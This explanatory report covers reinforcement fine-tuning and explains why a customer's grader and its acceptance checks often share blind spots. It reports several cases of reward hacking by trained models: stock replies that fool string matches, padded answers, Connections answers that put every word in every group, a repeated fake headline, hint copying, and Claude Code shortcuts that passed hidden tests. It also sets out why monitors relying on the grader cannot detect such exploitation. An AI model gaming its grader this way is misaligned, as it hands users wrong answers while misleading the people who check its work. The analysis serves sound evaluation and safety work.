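# Shared blind spots between a customer's reinforcement fine-tuning grader and its production acceptance checks

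## What a customer's grader and acceptance checks each do

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts an existing AI model to a company's own task. The company writes a grader, which is a scoring rule for the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company also runs acceptance checks, the tests that decide whether the tuned model may go into production and stay there. The grader and an acceptance check can have a shared blind spot, which is a kind of error that both let through. Suppose an insurer tunes a model to answer yes-or-no questions about supplier contracts, with a grader that gives full marks to any reply containing the right word. After training, the average score is close to 100 percent. It is just as high on 300 questions that the insurer kept out of training, and the dashboard for live traffic shows well-formed replies arriving on time. Then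 a lawyer reads fifty of the replies and finds that the model says "Yes" to nearly everything, in wording that also contains "No". The test on new questions missed the error because it searched for the same word as the grader, and the dashboard missed it because it did not measure correctness.

### The training loop

The customer supplies a file of prompts, usually with a reference answer for each, and sets some of them aside as a validation split. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service then works through the prompts in batches. For each batch, it samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on every answer, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* uses 32 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, so the grader scores 512 answers per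 training step.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) names its update rule in AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*: Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In its standard form, GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If answer *i* has score *r*ᵢ, training pushes its probability up or down in proportion to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

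If two of eight answers score 1 and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each high scorer gets +1.73 and each low scorer gets −0.58. The formula uses no other information about an answer's quality. If one high scorer came from a correct reading of the contract and the other from a trick of wording, both get +1.73.

When every answer in a group has the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. This is why OpenAI tells customers that RFT cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task, and why AWS suggests starting with ordinary supervised fine-tuning if the scores are always zero. Training can likewise amplify a trick only after the model has produced it by chance, but at 512 answers a step, a trick that turns up once in a thousand answers will appear about every second step.

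### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a string match. OpenAI's *Graders* describes tests for whether the answer equals, differs from, or contains the reference. A text-similarity grader gives partial credit for wording close to the reference, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and word sequences. A code grader is a function the customer writes that takes the answer and the matching dataset row and returns a number. For programming tasks, the function can run a test suite. A model judge is a language model instructed to score another model's answers, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

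Customers can also combine graders. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers security questionnaires about a fictional company. Half of the score comes from an exact match on a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the other half from GPT-4o, which rates the explanation against the company's security policy.

The other large providers offer a similar range. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists string matching, code, a model judge (called an "autorater"), a scoring service that the customer hosts, and weighted averages of these. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, customers tuning Amazon's Nova models choose between a model judge and a Lambda function, which is custom code running in Amazon's cloud. Microsoft (2026) recommends string matching and code by default because they are cheaper and more reproducible, and model judges only for open-ended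 output that no simple rule can score.

A grader can give reproducible scores that are wrong, and each kind of grader fails differently. A string match ignores everything around the matching text. Text similarity barely separates "the supplier may terminate" from "the supplier may not terminate". A test suite covers only the cases its author thought of, and a model judge may give high marks to a fluent defence of a wrong conclusion. In a weighted score, one part can make up for another, so a wrong label with a flawless explanation still earns 0.5 in the security example.

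### Accepted errors and reward hacking

An accepted error is an answer that the grader scores as good even though it fails the real task. If the grader returns a fraction, "good" means above the customer's pass mark.

A sample rule in Google Cloud's documentation shows how easily a blind spot arises. The rule inserts the reference answer into a search pattern, so when the reference is "Yes", it accepts any reply containing "Yes". Applied to the insurer's contracts, it would accept the reply "Yes. Nothing in the contract forbids it." even when the reference is "No", because "Nothing" begins with "No". Google offers the rule only to illustrate syntax, and the same documentation describes two fixes available to a customer who notices the problem: an exact match, and a preliminary step that extracts only the text between answer tags.

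Reward hacking is learning to raise the grader's score by producing errors it accepts instead of doing the task. Any model produces some of these errors by accident, but training changes how many, because it reinforces whatever scores best. Suppose the insurer's model reads contracts correctly 80 percent of the time. Reading the contract then earns full marks on 80 percent of the prompts, while answering "Yes. Nothing in the contract forbids it" earns full marks on all of them, so training reinforces the stock answer.

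OpenAI calls this problem "grader hacking" when a model judge does the scoring, and says the sign is high marks from the judge but poor marks from human experts. Microsoft gives the example of a model that calls the wrong software tool in a format that still passes the pattern checks. OpenAI also advises customers to make tasks "guess-proof", for instance by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. A model can get the insurer's yes-or-no questions right by guessing, even before training.

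### The gates between training and users

A tuned model passes through three gates: the score on the validation split, the customer's own evaluation set, and the monitoring of live traffic.

The service computes the validation score at intervals during training by running the customer's grader on the prompts set aside at the start. Each time it computes this score, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training, and it keeps the three checkpoints with the highest scores. A check on this score should catch overfitting, in which the model keeps improving on its training prompts but gets worse on others. AWS tells customers to look for this by watching for training scores that rise while validation scores fall. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also treats a wide gap between the two scores as a sign of reward hacking, although a trick that works on any prompt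 will not produce a gap.

For the next gate, the customer needs a held-out set of questions used only for evaluation. The validation split does not quite qualify, since its scores help to choose the checkpoint. OpenAI advises customers to inspect the finished model on a representative set of prompts before deployment, because a high score may come from reward hacking, and Microsoft asks for held-out questions that reflect diverse, real-world use. This gate should catch the grader's mistakes and faults it never scored, such as invented citations or a tone that customers dislike. Its success depends on how the customer scores the answers, and OpenAI's evaluation product used the same graders as its training service. Some checks at this stage are much less formal. In the demonstration that accompanied Amazon's launch, AWS tried the tuned model by hand in a "playground" before putting it into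 an application.

Once users arrive, monitoring software records requests and replies, and may score some of them automatically. Microsoft (2026) announced such tools for AI agents built on any framework, along with an evaluator that generates its own rubric from a description of the agent. Google sells a comparable service, and its *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* describes both model judges and code-based metrics. Monitoring should catch what no test set contained, such as new kinds of question, changed documents or a rise in complaints. But live questions come without reference answers, so monitoring seldom measures correctness directly.

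The provider may also run its own safety checks before deployment. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. These tests don't measure how well the model does the customer's task, so a model that misreads every supplier contract could still pass.

### Hosted services in December 2026

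OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, but they seem to have no OpenAI model on which to start an RFT job after 23 October 2026. The only model in OpenAI's RFT guide is o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives that October date for the shutdown of o4-mini and the versions tuned from it.

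OpenAI has also scheduled its evaluation tools, the Evals dashboard and API, to shut down on 30 November 2026, and it directs customers to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. All nine models that OpenAI lists as possible judges are scheduled to shut down by 14 January 2027, so a company whose acceptance checks use one of them must choose a new judge in any case.

Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform and is keeping RFT available there for longer. RFT on o4-mini became generally available in September 2025 (Muralidharan, 2025, *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*). Under Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026, the base model retires on 16 October 2026, but existing customers can keep training it until at least 16 April 2027 and run their tuned versions until 16 October 2027. Microsoft also offers RFT on GPT-5, but only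 by invitation, so a company new to Foundry needs an invitation to use RFT there. The GPT-5 base model is due to retire in February 2027 under the same schedule.

Amazon and Google have moved in the other direction. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, introduced RFT on 3 December 2025 for one model, Nova 2 Lite (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains*, 2025). By August 2026, AWS had added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Google Cloud offers RFT on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model, through a beta version of its API (*About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*). Fireworks AI, a smaller host, has stopped taking new jobs for its managed RFT service and points customers to its Training API instead.

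### What the customer of a closed model can inspect

Customers can read the model's answers from training. OpenAI stored the prompts, sampled answers and grader output for each validation step, so that a customer could compare the model's behaviour early and late in training. Google Cloud specifies that a customer who hosts the scoring service receives every answer the service has to score, along with the training step number. That customer can keep all the answers, whereas OpenAI's code graders can't export any because they run without network access.

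The customer can also see average scores for the training and validation prompts, all computed with its own scoring rule. When the customer combines several graders, OpenAI breaks these scores down by grader, which helps show whether one component is rising at the expense of another.

The provider keeps the weights. An OpenAI customer gets a model name to use in requests, and a Google customer gets an endpoint, an address that accepts prompts and returns answers. Google Cloud writes a tuning job's output files to the customer's storage only for open models. Without the weights, the customer cannot examine the model's internal workings and has to judge it by its behaviour.

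The most awkward gap is in checking reasoning text. Reasoning models such as o4-mini write out intermediate steps before they answer, and RFT reinforces those steps along with the answers that score well. Yet the training metrics from OpenAI and Microsoft include the reasoning only as a count of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. OpenAI passes a grader the answer's text and any tool calls, but not the reasoning. If the insurer's model had stopped consulting the contracts, its average reasoning length might well have dropped, but it would also have dropped if the model had become more efficient at reading them.

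## How acceptance checks come to be built from the grader

A customer who can judge a model only by its answers needs a way to score them. The grader is already written and connected to the data, so the easiest acceptance check is to run it again on the finished model. A check with new code can still have the same errors as the grader if it uses the same reference answers, rubric or judge model, or if the same people wrote it. The version of the model being checked may also have been chosen based on its grader score.

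### The same scoring function

OpenAI used the same graders for training and evaluation. It also automatically created an evaluation for every RFT job and added a run to it at each validation step. By the end of the job, the customer had a series of what looked like test reports, but every score in them came from the training grader. Microsoft also creates an evaluation for each RFT job on Foundry and suggests using its results to decide when to stop training.

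A customer can also turn an existing evaluation into the grader. OpenAI tells customers to run evaluations before they try RFT, and a company with a good evaluation already has a grader ready to use. In a tutorial on school mathematics problems, Fireworks AI has the customer test an "evaluator" locally and then use it in an RFT job. Once that job starts, the evaluator is no longer an independent check on the model, because the model is being trained to score higher on it.

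Amazon's service for agents (models that carry out a task in several steps, using software tools) links the grader and the acceptance checks more closely. According to AWS's *Creating assets for multi-turn reinforcement learning*, the customer's own agent code works through each training task and returns the reward. AWS's *Model evaluation* explains that the customer can test the trained model by passing the finished training job to an evaluator, which copies the agent's settings from that job. The training reward therefore also determines the test results, unless the customer changes the agent's code. AWS counts an attempt as a success when its reward reaches a threshold, which is 1 by default. It reports several success rates, including pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. A trick that the reward code always accepts will score 100 percent on pass^k for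 any *k*.

Some suppliers present this combination as a strength. Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026) describes a training "environment" as a practice version of a company's workflow, with its steps, tools, data and a rubric for the outcome. Microsoft argues that "an environment already contains its eval", so the same software both runs the agent through the work and grades it. The AI company Prime Intellect takes the same approach in Verifiers, its library for building environments. Its *Overview* defines an environment as a set of tasks, the tools around the model and a reward function or rubric, which developers can use for training or evaluation. This documentation covers a version that Prime Intellect is retiring.

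### A refund rule with "not" removed

Amazon also lets customers test a finished model with a reward function on its own, without an agent. AWS's *RFT evaluation* includes sample code for such a function, which calculates

score = number of different reference words found in the answer / number of different words in the reference.

The code ignores capitalisation, punctuation and word order, and it doesn't penalise extra words. It reports the result both as the overall score and as "accuracy".

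To see what this function measures, suppose a shop tunes a model to answer questions about its policies. The reference answer is "Refunds are not allowed after 30 days", which has seven different words.

| Model's answer | Reference words found | Score | Agrees with the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds are allowed after 30 days | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | No |
| Refunds are allowed after 30 days, not before | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | No |
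| You cannot get your money back once 30 days have passed | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | Yes |

The first two answers contradict the policy but score much higher than a correct paraphrase. The same problem can arise on topics other than refunds. If a reference has at least five different words, including "not", an answer that leaves out only "not" scores at least 0.8.

AWS's guide to interpreting the overall score labels the range from 0.8 to 1.0 "Excellent" and lists the action as "Model ready for deployment". One wrong answer would hardly affect the average over a test set. But if the test set consisted mainly of rules like this one, a model that dropped "not" from all of them would score in the top band. AWS describes the bands as general guidelines and tells customers to set their own thresholds. But a stricter threshold wouldn't help the shop, since a wrong answer already gets a perfect score.

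The function is only sample code, and a careful customer would replace it. Amazon also lets customers set the evaluation function separately from the training function, so the shop could train with word overlap and test with something better. Still, AWS recommends this kind of evaluation partly because it compares model versions using consistent reward criteria. AWS's *RFT evaluation*, in the edition for Amazon's European cloud, lists deploying the model to production as the next step after a satisfactory result.

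### The same reference answers and tests

If the shop writes a much better comparison function but keeps its file of reference answers, the new function will still compare answers against any mistakes in that file. For example, if the policy changed last month and the file still has the old refund period, the grader will reward the outdated answer and the check will pass it.

Reference answers can be wrong in ways that are harder to spot. A sample task in AWS's documentation for agents asks for a database query that lists "all countries" with their current population and their average population over the last five years. The reference query joins two tables in a way that drops any country with no population record from those years. If the database contained such a country, a model that included it would answer the question as asked but not match the reference. A grader that compared query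 results would mark that model down, and so would a separately written check that used the same reference.

For programming tasks, the reference is often a set of tests. One example in AWS's evaluation guide asks for a function that adds two numbers and supplies three tests: 3 and 5 should give 8, 10 and −2 should give 8, and 0 and 0 should give 0. A program that returns 0 when both inputs are 0, and 8 in every other case, passes all three. AWS advises customers to include edge cases, and a real test suite would be longer. But rerunning a suite of any length at acceptance will pass the same wrong programs it passed in training.

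A customer with no reference answers may ask a language model to write them. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes how the startup OpenPipe trained an assistant to answer questions about an email inbox. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro batches of 20 emails and had it write realistic questions and answers. Filtering out unnatural questions left a few thousand pairs. A model judge then compared the assistant's answers with Gemini's. The trained assistant reached 96 percent accuracy, against 90 percent for o3, a larger OpenAI model. If Gemini had consistently misread some kind of message, such as a forwarded email with two dates, the mistake would have entered every set of questions drawn from that pool. The assistant could then have raised its measured accuracy by learning the same mistake.

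Ordinary software can link training and test data. AWS recommends generating the prompts for both from the same code so that their formats stay identical, which is sensible because an agent can fail a test merely by misreading the format. In Amazon's more complex examples, however, the prompt record includes the reference answer, so a bug in the code that fills in that field would affect both datasets.

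### The same rubric and judge model

When a language model does the scoring, the customer writes a rubric for good answers, which is at least as easy to copy as code. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) follows one such rubric from training to the final test. The task was to respond to a description of a patient with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI drew 100 training and 100 test questions from a public dataset and used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

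The first rubric added up points for resemblance to the reference answer: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for a disease in the same family and 0.15 for a shared term. The model learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", for example, the model gave a dose and added nitroglycerin. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points without any gain in clinical accuracy. OpenAI noticed the padding and wrote a stricter rubric with examples of good and bad answers.

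OpenAI then trained the model with the new rubric and compared it with the original o4-mini on the 100 test questions. Averaged over three runs, the tuned model scored about 0.72 and the original about 0.67, which OpenAI describes as a gain of about five points in accuracy. The judge, the rubric and the source of the reference answers were the same as in training. The comparison therefore shows that the tuned model scored higher with this judge on questions outside the training set, but not how much of the gain came from better medical answers.

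The new rubric also has a weakness in that it gives "left" as an example of a harmless modifier, so an answer that names the correct condition on the wrong side of the body can lose very little. In an invented example, the reference is "left kidney stone" and the model answers "right kidney stone". If the judge treats the side as a harmless modifier, the clinical part of the score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Similar spelling adds about 0.08 and a penalty for the missing word "left" subtracts 0.05, for a total of about 0.79, which is above the grader's pass mark of 0.75. Any acceptance check that used this rubric would be just as lenient on wrong-side errors, even with a different judge model.

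OpenAI had a second scorer, a string comparison from an early stage of the project, and the tuned model's score on it hardly improved. OpenAI had expected this because the string comparison rewards matching words, whereas the new judge rewards matching meanings. That explanation is reasonable, but a model that had learned what the judge scores highly without learning any medicine could produce the same pair of results. OpenAI says that review by medical experts is essential, but in its own example it used o3 instead of experts to check and revise the rubrics.

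If the acceptance check uses a new rubric but keeps the grader's judge model, the two can still share blind spots. A judge that can't tell two drug names apart will probably confuse them under any rubric. Some services give customers little choice of judge. Microsoft's RFT guide lists GPT-4o and o3-mini, and in April 2026 Microsoft added three versions of GPT-4.1. OpenAI made all five. A customer can use another company's model for the acceptance check, but that requires a separate account and recalibration.

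### The same authors and assumptions

A team can replace the code, the references and the judge and still repeat an error because nobody on the team has thought of it. Corbitt gives an example from the *New York Times* puzzle Connections, in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. An OpenPipe engineer was training a model to solve these puzzles and made little progress until the score jumped at around step 40. The engineer announced that the model had solved the game, but the team looked at the answers and found that it was putting all 16 words into every group. This got a perfect score because the scoring code checked whether each group contained the right words, but not whether it contained only four.

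Any human player takes the four-word limit for granted, which is presumably why the code did not check it. If the engineer had written a separate acceptance test that afternoon, it could easily have had the same gap. The team found the error by reading the model's output.

In Corbitt's other example, the problem began with the choice of what to measure. Corbitt was training a model to write titles for posts on the technology forum Hacker News, and scored the titles with a second model that predicted how many votes a post would get. The titles improved for the first thousand or so training steps. Then the model began to give every post the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce". The predictor was probably right that people would vote for it, but the score did not measure whether the title was true of the post, and neither would a test on real votes. Corbitt fixed the problem by adding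 a judge that compared each title with the post's text.

A customer can also import assumptions from templates written by other people. Amazon Bedrock came with seven reward templates at its launch, and AWS lists ready-made judge instructions for tasks such as summarising a document or answering from supplied sources. These templates save work, and their authors may know more about scoring than the customer. But if a customer builds both the grader and the acceptance check from the same template, anything the template omits will be missing from both unless the customer adds it.

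### Checkpoints chosen by the grader

OpenAI keeps only the three highest-scoring checkpoints, so if the grader has a blind spot, the best model can be discarded before anyone tests it independently.

The invented figures below show how, using 100 validation answers at each of five checkpoints. A pass-or-fail grader scores the answers, accepting every correct one and some wrong ones. The last column gives the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong.

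| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Grader's score | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 70 | 4 | 74 | 5% |
| Step 20 | 78 | 5 | 83 | 6% |
| Step 30 | 76 | 12 | 88 | 14% |
| Step 40 | 60 | 33 | 93 | 35% |
| Step 50 | 45 | 52 | 97 | 54% |

The model is most accurate at step 20. After that, wrong answers that the grader accepts increase faster than correct answers decline, so the score keeps rising. The service keeps only the checkpoints from steps 30, 40 and 50. A customer who deploys the one with the top score gets a model that is right 45 percent of the time, worse than any other checkpoint. A customer who has an expert compare the three will choose step 30, which is only two points less accurate than step 20. If the model had learned the trick a little earlier, all three checkpoints might be badly affected, and even a perfect acceptance check could only reject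 them.

OpenAI let customers pause a job, which created a snapshot of the model at that point, and test the snapshot on a held-out set before deciding whether to continue. This helped only if the customer suspected a problem while the scores were still improving and had a way to score the snapshot other than the grader.

Customers can also reuse their monitoring questions in the final test. In the medical example, OpenAI used its 100 test questions to track progress during training, then used the same 100 for the final comparison. If a customer picks the checkpoint that scores highest on a set of questions, some of that checkpoint's lead will usually be luck. Reusing those questions in the final test would therefore slightly inflate the result, even if the grader made no mistakes.

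Selecting by score can exploit a blind spot even when the model's weights don't change. Microsoft sells an "agent optimizer" that rewrites an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, scores each version against the customer's criteria and deploys the highest-scoring one. In Microsoft's example, a customer-support agent's rubric score rises from 0.60 to 0.92. The optimizer chose versions by that same rubric, so the 0.92 needs to be confirmed by another measure, just as a high training reward does.

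### Why companies reuse the grader

Customers reuse the grader partly to save money. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning* promotes RFT as a way to avoid large labelled datasets and expensive human annotation. A customer who chooses RFT for that reason is unlikely to have many expert judgments available for testing. OpenPipe's email assistant took about $80 of computing time and a week of an experienced engineer's work. If a lawyer needed five minutes to check each answer from the insurer's contract model, 300 answers would take 25 hours, which could easily cost more than the computing time for a training run like OpenPipe's. The lawyer would have to repeat the work for each new version of the model, while the grader can score the same number of answers in minutes.

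A good grader also takes effort to build. OpenPipe had to adjust its judge several times before the judge's verdicts matched the team's view of what counted as a correct answer. OpenAI advises customers to use RFT only for tasks on which experts working independently reach the same answer. A company that has already had its few experts settle the references and the rubric may see little reason to pay them to do it again for the acceptance checks, especially if it expects the same result.

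Customers also have a technical reason to reuse the grader. To find out whether a model has merely memorised its training questions, the customer has to score old and new questions by the same rule. Otherwise, a lower score on the new questions could come from the change of rule. Comparing checkpoints or tracking a model from month to month requires a single rule for the same reason. The grader suits all of these purposes, but none of them tests whether the grader is right, even when it marks answers to new questions or live traffic.

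Providers warn customers about this. OpenAI advised them to inspect the finished model, and also suggested using the stored evaluation runs to look for answers the grader had scored too leniently or too harshly. AWS tells customers to confirm that an agent is solving the real task, and to watch measures such as the number of steps it takes and the tools it uses. Its *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* recommends setting up an external evaluation. But the services run the grader automatically, while customers have to arrange for someone to read the answers and set up the external evaluation themselves.

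OpenAI's plan to shut down its evaluation tools, including graders, gave customers a reason to review their checks. A company that copied its old scoring rules into Promptfoo would also have copied the blind spots in those rules.

### What the provider's safety screening covers

OpenAI screens tuned models separately from the customer's grader, using none of the grader's code, references or rubric. This screening could still miss the refund error, because its 13 categories concern harmful or prohibited content. Besides those already mentioned, OpenAI tests for harassment, threats, propaganda, sexual content, violence and the exposure of sensitive data. A customer whose model fails can see which categories it failed.

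The category closest to the refund case is "advice", but it covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies. Telling a shopper that refunds are available after 30 days violates only the shop's policy, which OpenAI's screening does not check. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits its intended use.

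## Why new questions and training records do not expose an exploited grader

A high score from the grader can mislead a customer if the model has memorised the answers to its training questions or learned a trick that the grader accepts on any question. A held-out set of new questions exposes memorising, because the model has no stored answers to them. However, it does not expose the trick if the same grader, or a copy of its scoring rule, marks the new answers.

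### Memorising and exploiting

*Memory Dial* (2026) describes a method of training small language models with an adjustable pressure to memorise. As the pressure increased, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, got better at questions it had already seen, while its accuracy on unseen questions stayed flat. DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, scored 43.6 percent on unseen science questions at the lowest setting and 43.1 percent at the highest. Memorising therefore showed up as a gap between scores on seen and unseen questions.

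Exploiting the grader creates no such gap. The insurer's stock reply, "Yes. Nothing in the contract forbids it", works as well on new contracts as on old ones. The invented figures below assume that the model answered 80 percent of questions correctly before training and that the right answer is "Yes" for half of the contracts.

| What the model learned | Grader's score, training questions | Grader's score, new questions | Lawyer's score, new questions |
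|---|---|---|---|
| To read contracts better | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| The answers to the training questions | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| The stock reply | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A customer who sees only the grader's two scores would reject the model that memorised and deploy the one with the stock reply.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls these failures overfitting and over-optimisation. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores measure the same task on different questions. In over-optimisation, the model does improve at what the score measures, but the score measures the wrong thing. The slides for Lambert's *Lecture 9* add that this improvement extends to the validation set.

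*DeltaMem* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for models that manage an AI agent's memory. The validation reward followed the training reward closely, and both settled at around 0.75. The paper concludes that the reward produced robust generalisation without overfitting. The conclusion about overfitting is fair, but the two curves would also have matched if the models had found a way to exploit the grader that worked on every example.

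*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitation directly, using a task with a true score that software can compute exactly. The model has to name the features of a request that led an access policy to allow or block it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the software can check all of them to find the right features. The researchers trained a model with a flawed grader that scored how fully the named features determined the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones.

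The flawed grader gave the trained model an average of 0.940 on 96 examples from four policies kept out of training, while the model's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features where three were enough. Two models trained from the same starting point using the exact score instead of the flawed grader reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the task was learnable.

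The size of this effect is uncertain. In ten further runs with different software, the model trained on the flawed grader always ended with a lower score than the one trained on the exact score, clearly so in seven. But the gap was 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Some imperfect graders did no harm. Models trained with a grader that was missing one of the policy's rules still reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. In the only run that used a model judge, the true score reached 0.865, about the same as with exact scoring.

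### Tricks that new questions do catch

New questions can expose a trick if it depends on something in the training prompts. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as a problem ID. Training accuracy rose sharply as the model learned to use the ID, but test accuracy stagnated. In a similar experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model learned to copy a hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it.

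In both cases, the grader judged the answers correctly, but the questions were flawed. A held-out set reveals this kind of trick only if its questions lack the hint. Many customers make their held-out set by splitting one file at random, so if every row contains the hint, the held-out questions will too.

The opposite approach keeps the question and changes the scoring. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, hides some of each problem's tests from the model. Code written only to satisfy the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. In three cases, however, Anthropic's Claude Code found a shortcut that passed both sets, because the tests for that problem covered the possible inputs poorly. The researchers found no other hack that passed all the hidden tests of an unambiguous problem. Because hidden tests add information about what counts as correct, they can catch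 an exploit that new questions miss.

### Why the reward ignores the hacked share

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put the problem in mathematical form. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the research term for training with automatic checks. Their model describes each answer *y* to a prompt *x* by two numbers:

- *R*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
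- *c*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

They assume the grader accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepting wrong ones. The grader and the mix of prompts stay the same throughout training.

For the model being trained, the acceptance rate *p* is the probability that the grader accepts an answer, and the hacked share *q* is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. The model therefore gives a correct answer with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and an accepted error with probability *pq*.

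Training tries to raise the average reward, which is

1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*.

The average reward does not depend on what share of the accepted answers exploit the grader. If the grader accepts 90 percent of answers, the average reward is 0.9 whether all of the accepted answers are correct or none are.

To find when correctness falls, write ṗ and q̇ for the rates at which *p* and *q* change during training. By the product rule, correctness *p*(1 − *q*) changes at the rate (1 − *q*)ṗ − *p*q̇. It falls when

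*p*·q̇ > (1 − *q*)·ṗ.

The left-hand side is the correctness lost because accepted answers shift from correct ones to errors. The right-hand side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more answers, of which a fraction 1 − *q* are correct. Reward hacking begins when the loss exceeds the gain.

The table illustrates this with the five invented checkpoints used earlier to show how a grader picks the wrong model. It splits the change in correct answers per hundred into the two parts, using the average of *p* and *q* over each interval.

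| Training steps | Gain from higher acceptance | Loss from higher hacked share | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 8.5 | 0.5 | +8 |
| 20 to 30 | 4.5 | 6.5 | −2 |
| 30 to 40 | 3.8 | 19.8 | −16 |
| 40 to 50 | 2.2 | 17.2 | −15 |

In the first interval, the hacked share rises while the model is still improving, because acceptance grows fast enough to outweigh the loss.

Moya and colleagues prove their result for idealised training, which takes infinitely small steps in the exact direction that raises the reward fastest. In this setting the reward never falls, and it rises whenever correctness changes, because the model changes only while the reward is rising. If the inequality holds at even one moment, reward rises while correctness falls for some stretch of training.

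Whether the hacked share grows depends partly on where it starts. Take the simplest case, with one prompt and three possible answers: one correct, one accepted error and one that the grader rejects. The model has a separate adjustable weight for each answer. Training then changes the logarithm of the ratio between the accepted error and the correct answer at the rate

(1 − *p*) × (probability of the accepted error − probability of the correct answer).

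When the grader gives two accepted answers the same reward, training makes the more common one even more common. The model produces its own training examples, so the answer it gives more often is reinforced more often.

Real models use the same weights for many answers, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Moya and colleagues simulated a larger case with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, starting from an acceptance rate of two-thirds. When 10 percent of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with reward. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. Even when the starting share of wrong answers was fixed at 30 percent, changing only the features of the rejected answers could determine whether correctness eventually declined.

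### Two worlds with the same training record

Moya and colleagues consider a monitor, meaning any algorithm that searches training data for signs that the grader accepted wrong answers. They give it far more than a customer of a closed model receives: every prompt, sampled answer and grader verdict, as well as the model's weights, probabilities and gradients (the calculated directions of each update). It lacks only information about correctness from a source other than the grader.

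Suppose the insurer asks for the notice period in each contract, and the grader accepts either "60 days" or "two months". Whether these mean the same thing depends on a framework agreement that is not in the prompts. If the agreement treats them as equal, every accepted answer is correct, but if it counts notice strictly in days, "two months" is an error that the grader accepts.

The proof follows the same training run in both worlds, step by step:

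1. The model starts with the same weights in both worlds, so the records are identical before training.
2. Using the same random choices, training selects the same prompt and the model gives the same answer.
3. The grader returns the same verdict, because its rule makes no reference to the framework agreement.
4. The same verdict leads to the same update, so the models and records are still identical at the next step.

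Repeating the argument extends it to a run of any length. A monitor that receives identical records in both worlds must give identical results, so it either raises a false alarm in the world without errors or misses the errors in the other.

Adding randomness to the monitor doesn't help. It is still equally likely to raise an alarm in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. If it catches the problem 90 percent of the time in the second world, it also raises a false alarm 90 percent of the time in the first.

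The argument also applies to further queries to the same grader, even if the monitor chooses them based on earlier results. A held-out set scored by that grader therefore cannot show whether the model has exploited the grader. Even if the insurer added 300,000 new contracts, the model's answers and the grader's verdicts would be the same in both worlds.

Knowing that errors exist does not reveal which answers are wrong. For this second result, Moya and colleagues compare two worlds that both contain accepted errors but have the labels reversed. In one, "60 days" is right and "two months" is wrong, and in the other, the reverse is true. The records are again identical, so a monitor gives any given answer the same label in both worlds, and that label is right in exactly one of them. The monitor's error probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong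 with probability at least one half.

The reversed labels also limit how a customer can prevent the problem without more information. A change to training that makes "two months" less likely removes errors in one world and correct answers in the other. Many training systems penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much the hacked share can grow if it started small. But the penalty is the same in both worlds, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors while preserving correct answers.

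### Knowledge from outside the grader

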